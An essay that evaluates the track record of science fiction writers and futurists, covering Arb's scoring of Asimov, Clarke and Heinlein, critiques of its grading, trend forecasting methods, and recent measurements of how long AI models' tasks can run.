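Small computers surprised almost everybody. According to Snopes, forecasters generally took the technology of their day and imagined it bigger, faster and more powerful. Experts did the same. Vivian Bowden, who sold some of Britain's first computers, recalled that the mathematician Douglas Hartree told him around 1951 that three machines could do all the calculations the country would ever need. In the blog post *Computer Science Fiction*, the computer scientist John Regehr says his profession thought of few of the things people now commonly do on the Internet. He considers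 it "a huge handicap" that computer scientists know how people are supposed to use computers.

Computer scientists expected thinking machines from the start, and usually too soon. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would pass for a person at least 30 percent of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. In 1955 John McCarthy proposed that a small group of scientists could make significant progress on machine intelligence in a single summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

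By then, specialists were also writing about networks and small computers. J. C. R. Licklider, who funded computer research for the Pentagon, addressed a 1963 memo to members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network", his joke name for the researchers he hoped to connect. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that cheap integrated circuits would lead to home computers and "personal portable communications equipment".

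Later stories therefore deserve more blame than earlier ones. In 1940 a novelist had almost no experts to consult about computers, so the machines full of cams and levers that Heinlein described in 1942 were a reasonable guess. By the late 1960s, anyone who followed the engineers could have read about thinking machines, home computers and portable phones, yet Gibson put payphones in his future almost twenty years after Moore's article.

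How far ahead the story is set also matters. A novelist who took the experts' dates literally in 1965 would have put superhuman machines into a book about 1995 and been wrong. But Asimov's empire is many thousands of years away, so even if Good's date were a thousand years too early, the empire would have had thinking machines from the beginning, unless they were impossible or banned.

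## How well science fiction writers predicted when they tried

A writer's stories can be a poor guide even to what the writer expects. Isaac Asimov's first robot story is about a robot nursemaid that rescues a child. But in a forecast of 2014 for the New York Times, published in August 1964, he correctly predicted that robots would "neither be common nor very good" (quoted in The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet*, 2014). In 1949 Robert Heinlein included faster-than-light travel in a list of things that would not happen "soon, if ever", but he used it four years later in his novel *Starman Jones*.

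A test of these writers' foresight has to score what they seriously said about the future in essays, lectures and interviews. Most of these statements were predictions rather than forecasts, because few included a clear date and hardly any included a probability.

### The Arb study

In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), the research consultancy Arb scored hundreds of predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the work. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics often replied that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong.

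Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase and took the names that came up. This was a sensible way to avoid selecting writers whose predictions happened to come true, though some bias may remain. Readers may have stayed loyal to writers whose ideas aged well and forgotten equally popular ones whose ideas came to look silly.

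Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, which cover about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its researchers searched the files for wording typical of predictions, checked the results by hand, and hired contractors to help with scoring. They marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also noted whether it was about what technology could do or how it would affect the economy or culture, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. When a prediction had no clear date, they usually gave it the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

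They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction got a 1 if people generally knew it already, a 2 if experts agreed on it, and a 3 if it was speculative but in line with a trend. It got a 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 if it was "prescient", with no trend to go on.

Karnofsky's tables cover the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The last column below treats near misses and ambiguous cases as wrong.

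| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving those out | Hit rate, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology only | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

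Arb offered readers $5 for each score correction they prompted, and it has changed some scores since Karnofsky first drafted his essay. Karnofsky puts Heinlein's hit rate closer to 35 percent in his text, but his table gives 32 percent.

Leech concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky calls their record "fine". He finds Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. He thinks that together they did about as well as a thoughtful person would at any random task, but admits that he has no benchmark for "fine" and that others might read the same predictions differently.

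Arb left fiction out completely, so the study measures three men's predictions and provides almost no evidence about the genre. The omission matters because storytellers have to choose what happens and can't hedge as essayists can. According to Big Issue, Asimov liked to tell people about his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain and was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

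### Asimov's 2014

*Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964) contains many of Asimov's best predictions. He began by assuming there would be no nuclear war, because if one happened the future would "not be worth discussing". The predictions that follow all depend on this assumption, so the absence of nuclear war doesn't count as a correct prediction.

Isaac Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars" and that people would be planning a crewed expedition. This was correct, and restrained for a prediction made while the Apollo programme was under way. He also expected telephones with screens for studying documents and reading passages from books. Karnofsky says he would have found that impressive even in 2004.

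Asimov wrongly predicted cars that would travel a foot or two above the ground and transparent cubes that would show three-dimensional ballet. He also expected nuclear fission to supply more than half of humanity's power. In 2014 it supplied about 11 percent of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of all energy. He predicted a world population of 6.5 billion, which was about a tenth too low.

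Some of the predictions are hard to grade. Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov Predicts in 1964 What the World Will Look Like* (2025) quotes one about kitchen units that would prepare "automeals", making coffee and toast and frying, poaching or scrambling eggs. Plenty of kitchens had a machine that made coffee at the push of a button, but hardly any had one that poached an egg, so whether the prediction counts as correct depends on how strictly it is graded.

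Asimov's predictions about people were his least accurate. He expected machines to take over so much work that mankind would suffer badly from boredom, which he called his "most somber speculation" (reproduced in Mental Floss' *12 Predictions Isaac Asimov Made About 2014 in 1964*). Scientific American (2014) concluded that he found technology relatively easy to predict and human nature hard.

Arb's counts support that verdict for all three writers. Subtracting the pure technology predictions from the totals leaves those about how technology would affect the economy or culture. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 32 percent of these right, Clarke 40 percent and Heinlein 19 percent, and all three did better on pure technology. Arb dropped purely political predictions, so even a good score in this study would be little help in judging the endless Cold War or the galactic empire, which are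 largely claims about politics.

### Heinlein's 2000

In 1949 Heinlein wrote a list of predictions for the year 2000, which *Galaxy* published in 1952. Wharton reprints all nineteen in *Did Robert Heinlein's Predictions For The Year 2000 Pan Out?* In the best one, Heinlein predicted a telephone small enough to carry in a handbag and a house telephone that would record messages and transmit pictures. He also predicted that mankind would not destroy itself, which many of his colleagues doubted.

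Most of the other predictions failed. In these, people would find intelligent life on Mars, explore the whole solar system and start building a ship to the nearest star. They would cure cancer, the common cold and tooth decay, and travel at a thousand miles an hour for a cent a mile. A constitutional amendment would abolish American state lines in about 1990. Fish and yeast would replace beef as the main source of protein.

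He also wrote in 1949 that communism would "vanish from this planet". The Communist Party still governs China, but his prediction was closer to what happened than the futures in most Cold War stories of the next forty years.

Two admirers of science fiction disagree about the accuracy of Heinlein's list of predictions. In 1997 Justin Rye called it laughably inaccurate. Wright (2007), in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, replied that it was on the whole "both bold and accurate", yet he describes five of the first nine predictions as outright misses.

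Wright grades generously because he compares a prediction only with its most extreme opposite. Heinlein had written that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door", and Wright gives him a B because robot probes had reached the planets. Wright asks how absurd it would have been to predict that no rocket would ever leave the atmosphere. But in 1950 there were many possibilities between that and routine human travel to other planets. A grader who ignores them will pass almost any prediction that gets the direction of change right.

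Graders can also be too harsh. Heinlein said it was "utterly impossible" that the United States would start a preventive war, and Wright gives this a D because of the invasion of Iraq. The invasion was in 2003, three years after the date on the list.

Heinlein revised his predictions in 1966 and again in 1980. He admitted having fallen "flat on my face" over a housing breakthrough he had expected within fifteen years, but he defended many of the others. In his 1980 note on space, he wrote that there could be self-supporting colonies in orbit by 2000, but that the American space programme would most likely go on dwindling. He was right about the programme. The claim about colonies is harder to score because he may have been expressing a wish rather than making a prediction.

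A writer who makes many predictions may also contradict himself. Karnofsky was impressed to read Heinlein's prediction that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but then found a list in which Heinlein predicted that it would be cured. Predicting both outcomes guarantees one hit and one miss, a success rate of 50 percent.

### Luu's objections

Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded a number of futurists himself, thinks Karnofsky scored the three writers too kindly by leaving near misses out of his percentages. Luu would count them as wrong. The last column of the table does so, but it also counts ambiguous cases as wrong because Arb's marks do not separate the two, which makes it slightly stricter than Luu's standard. Asimov's score on technology drops from 73 to 48 percent, while Clarke's and Heinlein's scores drop by only six to eight points.

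Luu's complaint about vagueness is more serious. He would have refused to score several of the statements marked as right. In one, the author only asks questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting, so it could not have turned out wrong. In another, the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". A third, that the effects of pollution will become more apparent, predicts only that an existing trend will continue.

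Statements like these raise the hit rate because they can hardly ever count as misses. If, for example, a fifth of Clarke's 129 correct predictions were of this kind, removing them would cut his overall score from 47 to about 41 percent. Nobody knows the real share, because finding it would mean judging every prediction again.

As Luu notes, Arb acknowledged in its report that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none gave a year by which a technology would pass some measurable level. As an example of a precise forecast, Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's organization, cites a 1972 prediction that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so we can measure the forecast's error, which we can't do for the prediction of "automeals".

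Luu accepts that even on a stricter count the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists he had graded, but he objects mainly to the conclusion Karnofsky draws from this. Karnofsky argues that if novelists' casual guesses were fine, careful modern forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously, since forecasters spent thousands of hours on them and stated probabilities. Luu replies that Karnofsky repeatedly rounds toward his own conclusion, and that attaching a probability to a poorly supported estimate does not make it accurate. Both could be partly right. The study undermines the claim that nobody can say anything useful about technology decades ahead, but hit rates for vague predictions can't show how reliable a precise one is.

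### Scoring by machine

Reading and scoring so much text takes a lot of work, which limits how many writers anyone can check. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer describes a 2025 attempt by the organization Sage to have language models do this work. He gave them one Toronto Star article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in it, and the model found 15. Ten predictions were on both lists, and the model and Arb gave the same score to seven of them.

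Two of the four predictions that the model missed were about birth rates and population policy. Spicer suspects that the model excluded them as unrelated to technology. The other two, about a space station and a return to the Moon, were probably merged into broader predictions about space.

Seven out of ten is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The model tended to score more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted his instructions several times to bring the two closer together, so their agreement partly reflects those adjustments. He also reports a single run that he considered representative. Of the two models, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, and o1 found between 12 and 17.

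Both models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably score more consistently. But consistency would not settle whether to count a near miss as a miss, and Spicer did not ask the models to judge difficulty, which he expected to be harder. Automated scoring would be most useful for checking how much the results change under different scoring rules.

### Fourteen letters to 2012

In 1987 the Writers of the Future contest asked science fiction writers and a few scientists what life would be like in 2012, and sealed their answers in a time capsule. Wharton's *What Science Fiction Writers In 1987 Predicted For 2012* reprints fourteen letters, twelve by science fiction writers and two by the physicists Gerald Feinberg and Sheldon Glashow. There may have been more, since Smithsonian Magazine (2012) reports that 24 science fiction writers contributed.

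The letters make it possible to see how often writers believed in their own genre's conventions.

| Convention | Letters out of 14 | What they say |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing Cold War | 1 | Gene Wolfe has America and the Soviet Union in "an uneasy accord" |
| Nuclear war | 0 predict it, 5 mention it | Asimov and Feinberg set it aside, Glashow and Wolfe say it has not happened, and Frederik Pohl calls it the likeliest future but predicts peace |
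| People living or based in space | 4 | Gregory Benford, Pohl, Wolfe and Roger Zelazny |

Only Wolfe clearly predicted that the superpower rivalry would continue, at a time when novelists were still extending it for decades or centuries in their fiction. This is further evidence that writers used the Cold War because it was useful in stories, not because they were sure it would last. But none of the fourteen predicted the Soviet collapse, which was only four years away. Orson Scott Card expected the United States to lose its position as a superpower by 2012.

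The absence of nuclear war should be interpreted more cautiously, because anyone writing a letter to the future assumes that somebody will be alive to read it. Pohl joked about this by promising his readers world peace, clean water and the living standard of a 1987 millionaire, then explaining that all the evidence pointed to nuclear war. He did not see how he could lose the bet, since nobody would be around to read the letter if he was wrong. Wharton counts Pohl's utopia as a "swing-and-a-miss", but Pohl had said it was improbable. Scoring the prediction without considering his confidence in it would suggest the opposite of what he believed.

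Of the three conventions, space settlement persisted most in the writers' forecasts, and it was wrong. Benford expected bases on the Moon and a completed expedition to Mars. Wolfe was closer, predicting that an insignificant number of people would live in space, though he put some of them on the Moon.

Wolfe predicted a world population of under 6 billion, Benford nearly 8 billion and Asimov 8 to 10 billion. The actual figure was about 7.1 billion, so all three missed, but the average of their guesses would have been close. Benford also predicted that the Dow Jones share index would be at 8,400, when it spent most of 2012 around 13,000. Anyone can check how wrong these predictions were, which makes them some of the most useful in the capsule.

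The Kurzweil Library's *1987 time-capsule predictions for 2012* (2012) notes that the Web, smartphones and applications of AI are missing from the predictions. The point about AI is a little unfair to Jerry Pournelle, whose entire letter is a prediction that a computer will win two prizes for new writers. He was wrong about 2012, but the idea looks less far-fetched now. Zelazny ended his letter with a plug for a novel to be published in "both computerized and printed versions" for Christmas 2012. E-books were common by then, so his joke was one of the capsule's more accurate predictions.

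### The professionals' record

Novelists' scores are more informative when compared with those of professional forecasters. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became the best-known futurist of his day, wrote *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organization Kahn had helped found, and listed one hundred technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century.

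In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 percent of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, the cutoff for counting as accurate. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defence.

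About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's predictions in computing and communications were right. In *the future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argues that extrapolating from the pace of change in 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport, medicine and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener therefore did best in the field that mid-century fiction had handled worst, although by 1967 they could read what engineers were saying about it.

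They were also much too confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" for each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they meant more than that most of the items were fairly likely, because they added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations at roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five, or about 17 to 83 percent. They must therefore have given the items on the main list more than 83 percent. If so, they expected at least 83 hits and got about 45.

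The three novelists gave no probabilities, so none of them can be shown to have been that overconfident. Asimov's overall hit rate was 44 percent and Clarke's was 47, almost the same as the professionals', but these rates do not show that novelists predict as well as professional futurists.

### Why the difficulty matters

A hit rate doesn't measure forecasting skill unless we also know how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. Suppose two people each make a hundred predictions and get fifty right. If well-informed people at the time gave each of the first person's predictions a 10 percent chance, we would expect about ten hits, and fifty is astonishing. The second person, whose predictions were each given a 90 percent chance, did much worse than the ninety hits we would expect from the consensus.

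Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 surveyed experts on how likely Kahn and Wiener's innovations were. Without such a survey, 45 percent could be a very good score or a very bad one. Arb tried to make up for the lack of a survey with difficulty ratings, and Karnofsky's tables allow a comparison. The scores below exclude ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Difficult predictions (rated 4 or 5) | Easier predictions (rated 1 to 3) |
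|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 of 21 right (48%) | 13 of 31 right (42%) |
| Clarke | 14 of 24 right (58%) | 115 of 253 right (45%) |
| Heinlein | 1 of 17 right (6%) | 18 of 43 right (42%) |

Heinlein, Asimov and Clarke did about equally well on the easier predictions. Heinlein's poor results in this study come almost entirely from the difficult ones. Asimov ranks well in large part because he attempted difficult predictions so often. They make up more than 40 percent of his predictions, counting ambiguous ones, and only about 9 percent of Clarke's. Karnofsky can therefore reasonably rank Asimov above Clarke, even though Clarke's overall hit rate was slightly higher.

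In the table, Asimov and Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the easy ones, the opposite of what we would expect. With so few cases, this may be chance. But the raters worked in 2022 and knew how the predictions had turned out, and the highest difficulty grade was labelled "prescient", a word hardly anyone would apply to a failed prediction. If being correct made a prediction more likely to get a high difficulty rating, the scale partly measures success.

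Hindsight can also make people give a prediction too little credit. Leech writes that he "very often smirked at a claim" before realizing that it had come true under a different name. Once something is ordinary, people forget that it used to sound ridiculous and may rate it as easy to predict.

The most impressive figures in the study come from small samples. Asimov got five out of six difficult technology predictions with clear dates right, or 83 percent. A forecaster whose true hit rate was 50 percent would do at least that well about one time in nine. Clarke got six out of eleven right in the same category. His score would have been seven out of twelve if Arb had not lowered one prediction's difficulty to 3, a change that Karnofsky disputes.

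### What a fair test of the stories would need

Scoring fiction would be harder than scoring essays. A story has hundreds of details, few of which its author meant as predictions, and picking out the predictions afterwards would favor details that came true. Starting from famous books would also bias the score, since a novel may be famous partly because something in it came true.

A better method would start with a list of possible developments drawn up beforehand for another purpose, such as Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations. Albright counted about 45 that happened on time and 55 that did not. A researcher could take a random sample of magazine stories from before 1967, count how many innovations from each group appear in them, and calculate the likelihood ratio directly.

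Suppose the sample depicted 36 of the 45 innovations that happened and 44 of the 55 that did not. Both rates are 80 percent, so their ratio would be 1, and a reader could not use an innovation's appearance in the stories to judge whether it was coming. If the stories had depicted only 22 of the 55 that did not happen, or 40 percent, the ratio would be 2. A reader who gave an innovation a 5 percent chance could then raise that to nearly 10 percent after finding it in the sample.

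The researcher would have to fix the sample size in advance, because a large enough set of stories would contain nearly any prediction. The readers should not know how Albright's panel had voted, and they would need strict rules for counting predictions, since they would already know that some, such as human hibernation, have not come true. They should also note where a story had copied its setting from an earlier one. To find out whether the writers knew anything that other people did not, the researcher would have to run the same count on newspapers and popular science magazines of the period.

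Even then, the test would cover only innovations that two futurists had thought of by 1967, so a writer would get no credit for foreseeing anything else.

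## How trend forecasting works and where it fails

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener chose their hundred innovations by judgment, and the Big Three mostly wrote down what seemed likely to them. Trend forecasters instead start with something people have measured many times, such as the price of solar panels, and assume that its past pattern of change will continue. Unlike fiction writers, they don't have to make their predictions exciting. Their forecasts can still be badly wrong, and people made some of the wildest predictions of the twentieth century by extending trends on graphs.

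### From a price history to a probability

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) forecasts the price of solar modules up to 2030 and illustrates most of the steps of trend forecasting.

A forecaster first chooses a quantity that means the same thing every year, such as the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity. The price of a television set is a poor choice because modern sets are so much better than old ones that the price alone understates the progress.

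The next step is to collect the history. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond used the 33 yearly changes up to 2013 and fitted a simple pattern to them:

log price this year = log price last year + *μ* + noise

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, a fall of about 10 percent for solar modules. The noise is each year's deviation from that average, and it typically moved the price by about 15 percent.

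A forecaster also has to say how wrong the forecast might be. In this model a surprise never wears off, because next year's price starts from this year's. In its simplest version, the expected squared error after *τ* years is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *m* is the number of past yearly changes used. The *τ* comes from surprises adding up, and the *τ*²/*m* from having measured the average change imperfectly. Farmer and Lafond then widened the range because a surprise in one year tended to continue into the next. Their full formula gives roughly these figures, in 2013 dollars per watt:

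| Year | Central forecast | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Before relying on such a range, a forecaster should check the base rate, or how often similar trends have held up. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, and 13 showed no reliable fall in cost. Nuclear electricity had become more expensive. Without any data on solar power itself, a forecaster should therefore have allowed perhaps a one in five chance that its cost was not really falling. Its 33 years of falling prices make that much less likely.

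Trend forecasting can produce a probability that anyone can check. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling modules for about ten cents a watt, far below the forecast's central estimate but within its range.

### What a wrong answer costs

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the usual way to score a probability forecast, and lower scores are better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

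Suppose two people forecast that a bill will pass, one at 90 percent and the other at 60 percent, and it fails. The first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.6² = 0.36, where lower scores are better. If the bill had passed, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. The more confident forecaster therefore does slightly better when right and much worse when wrong. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

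Forecasters also get the best score, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.21 on average, where lower is better. One who exaggerates to 90 percent will average 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50 percent.

Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener must have meant a probability of at least 83 percent for each innovation. At 83 percent, their 45 hits and 55 misses would have given them an average score of about 0.39, which is worse than if they had given every innovation a 50 percent chance.

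### Testing the method on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on historical data. They picked a past year, looked only at the five most recent yearly changes in a technology's cost up to that point, and forecast the cost for every later year in the record, up to twenty years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting year and for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer, milk and many industrial chemicals. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

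The forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicted. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicted, so the solar forecast needed a wider range. On the longest forecasts, progress also tended to be a little slower than the trend implied.

So the method succeeded mainly at predicting the size of its own errors. With six years of data, it could not forecast a price twenty years later with any precision, but it could estimate roughly how far off the forecast would be. Experts often fail to predict either the price or the size of their error. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

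The test was easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that had not reliably improved, which they identified using the whole record. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which to drop. The data also came from whatever cost records researchers could find, and people probably keep better records of technologies that succeed.

Many analysts prefer Wright's law to a simple trend over time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size. When one method fails badly, the other is likely to fail too, so agreement between them is little more evidence than a single forecast.

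### Tetlock's tournaments

Costs follow unusually regular trends, but many of the questions people care about are political. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts were only slightly more accurate than chance and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent changes.

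Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers and won easily. Its best 2 percent, whom he called superforecasters, mostly stayed among the best the following year, so luck alone did not explain their success. They tended to start with a base rate, adjust it for the details of the case, and then revise their forecast often in small steps. About an hour's training in these habits improved other volunteers' scores.

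Most questions in the forecasting tournaments closed within a year or so. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock reports that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study fell towards chance about five years out, and that he knows of no evidence that anyone can forecast politics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. The tournaments are good evidence that careful forecasts of next year's elections can be accurate, but they provide almost no evidence for forecasts decades ahead, such as who will govern the Moon in 2060.

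### Near-infinite speed by 1982

Mid-century science fiction writers also drew trend curves. In 1961 G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, published "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" in John W. Campbell's magazine *Analog*, until recently called *Astounding*. Judith Merril reprinted part of it in an anthology as "How to Think a Science Fiction Story."

Stine's main evidence was a graph of the fastest speed people could travel. It began with a runner at 10 miles per hour and continued with a horse at 30, a train at 128 in 1905 and an aircraft at twice the speed of sound in 1952. Officers at the US Air Force's research office had drawn the graph in 1953 to persuade their superiors that spaceflight was coming. According to Stine, they used it to predict that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and Sputnik did so that October.

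This was an impressive success, and more cautious forecasters did much worse. Merril's introduction to the essay lists several of their predictions. Shortly after Sputnik, the director of a planetarium predicted that the first person would reach space in 1968 and that a trip to the Moon would follow around 2000. Early in 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969.

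Stine concluded that people should trust the curve even further. It bent upward even on logarithmic paper, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. He extended it and predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that this might be too conservative.

Stine's curve reached infinity because he assumed that the growth rate itself would keep rising, whereas exponential growth has a constant rate and never reaches infinity. Suppose a speed doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on. The times add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years, so the speed would double infinitely many times in that period. Any curve like this becomes infinite if extended far enough, whether it describes vehicles, populations or computers.

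Stine used the same reasoning to project that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He warned writers against following one curve while ignoring the rest, but all his curves were of the same kind, so consulting more of them only made him more confident.

In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 25,000 miles per hour on the way home from the Moon, and nobody has travelled much faster since. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, argues that Stine's speed curve joined "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories", one for each kind of vehicle, rather than following a single trend. Stine had noticed that each vehicle's speed rose sharply and then levelled off. The overall curve could keep rising only if somebody kept inventing faster kinds of vehicle, and the curve itself was no reason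 to expect that. Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would achieve near-infinite speed, and physicists had known since 1905 that nothing could go faster than light.

People are still tempted to extrapolate from speed charts. George Whitesides, who then ran the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic, said in a conference talk that people could reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases in speed resumed. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who described the talk on his blog, The Technium, replied that "not every log curve continues".

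### Kurzweil and the missing mechanism

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is the best-known trend forecaster of recent decades. His central idea is that technology helps people make better technology, so progress in computing and many other fields grows exponentially or faster. An admirer put his accuracy at 86 percent. Dan Luu, the programmer who criticized the scoring of the Big Three, graded the predictions behind that figure and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent.

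Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work, so he graded several other people too.

| Forecaster | Score | How they predicted, in Luu's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Assumed accelerating growth in nearly everything |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Interviewed scientists and put great faith in quantum technology |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | Extended existing trends with less exaggeration |
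| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Used detailed knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Bet against other people's rash claims |

The comparison is suggestive but unfair, as Luu partly acknowledges. He took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but chose Yegge and Caplan from memory because he wanted examples of success. Yegge made only nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years. Caplan's record of 23 wins is self-reported. Someone who bets only against unlikely events will also win often without learning much about what is coming.

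Luu's explanation of Kurzweil's errors is more convincing than the table because it rests on particular cases. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. People's remaining life expectancy would then grow as they aged. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide rise came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries, such as children's deaths from measles, which raises the average a great deal but doesn't help a ninety-year-old reach 150. Kurzweil had extrapolated the trend without asking what caused it, and reached nearly the same conclusion as Stine.

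Kurzweil did something similar with computer chips. Around 2000, engineers widely expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the speed gains they once had, and Luu says undergraduates learned this in class. Kurzweil instead fitted a curve that bent upward, partly by using a data point from before silicon chips existed.

Other assessors have scored Kurzweil higher, mainly because they counted differently. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. About 12 percent of all the ratings were "true", but when the ratings for each prediction are averaged, only 3 of the 105, or about 3 percent, come out as true. Karnofsky used the 12 percent figure, added the predictions rated "weakly true", and judged Kurzweil's record to be between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu counts anything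 short of true as a miss, while Kurzweil's admirers count a prediction as essentially correct if it came true a year or two late.

When Luu published his grades in 2022, Kurzweil's most famous prediction, that a computer would pass for a person in conversation by 2029, was not yet due. It looks much more likely to come true now than it did then. If it does, that would not make Kurzweil's other predictions accurate, but it would matter more than most of them.

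### How long a task an AI can finish

The most widely discussed trend today is in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model has a "time horizon" of two hours if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may take more or less time.

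When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the length of tasks the best models could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). The best public model could then handle tasks of about an hour. Extending the trend by a year gives a forecast of about 3.3 hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, more than three times the forecast, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

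*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Even a doubling every 135 days would have produced only about 6.5 hours.

Bolder forecasters had instead expected too much. Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments that models might reach eight hours by August 2025, but the best new model that month, GPT-5, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. Readers checked it against GPT-5 in comments on tdo's Shortform (2025). The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on a leading programming test by the end of that August, but the best score was about 75 percent. It also predicted that models would complete four-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the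 end of the year, while GPT-5 achieved that reliability only on tasks of about 25 minutes.

By November 2026, people were using the same scenario to support opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls reality "several months ahead" of it. He relies on a study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing.

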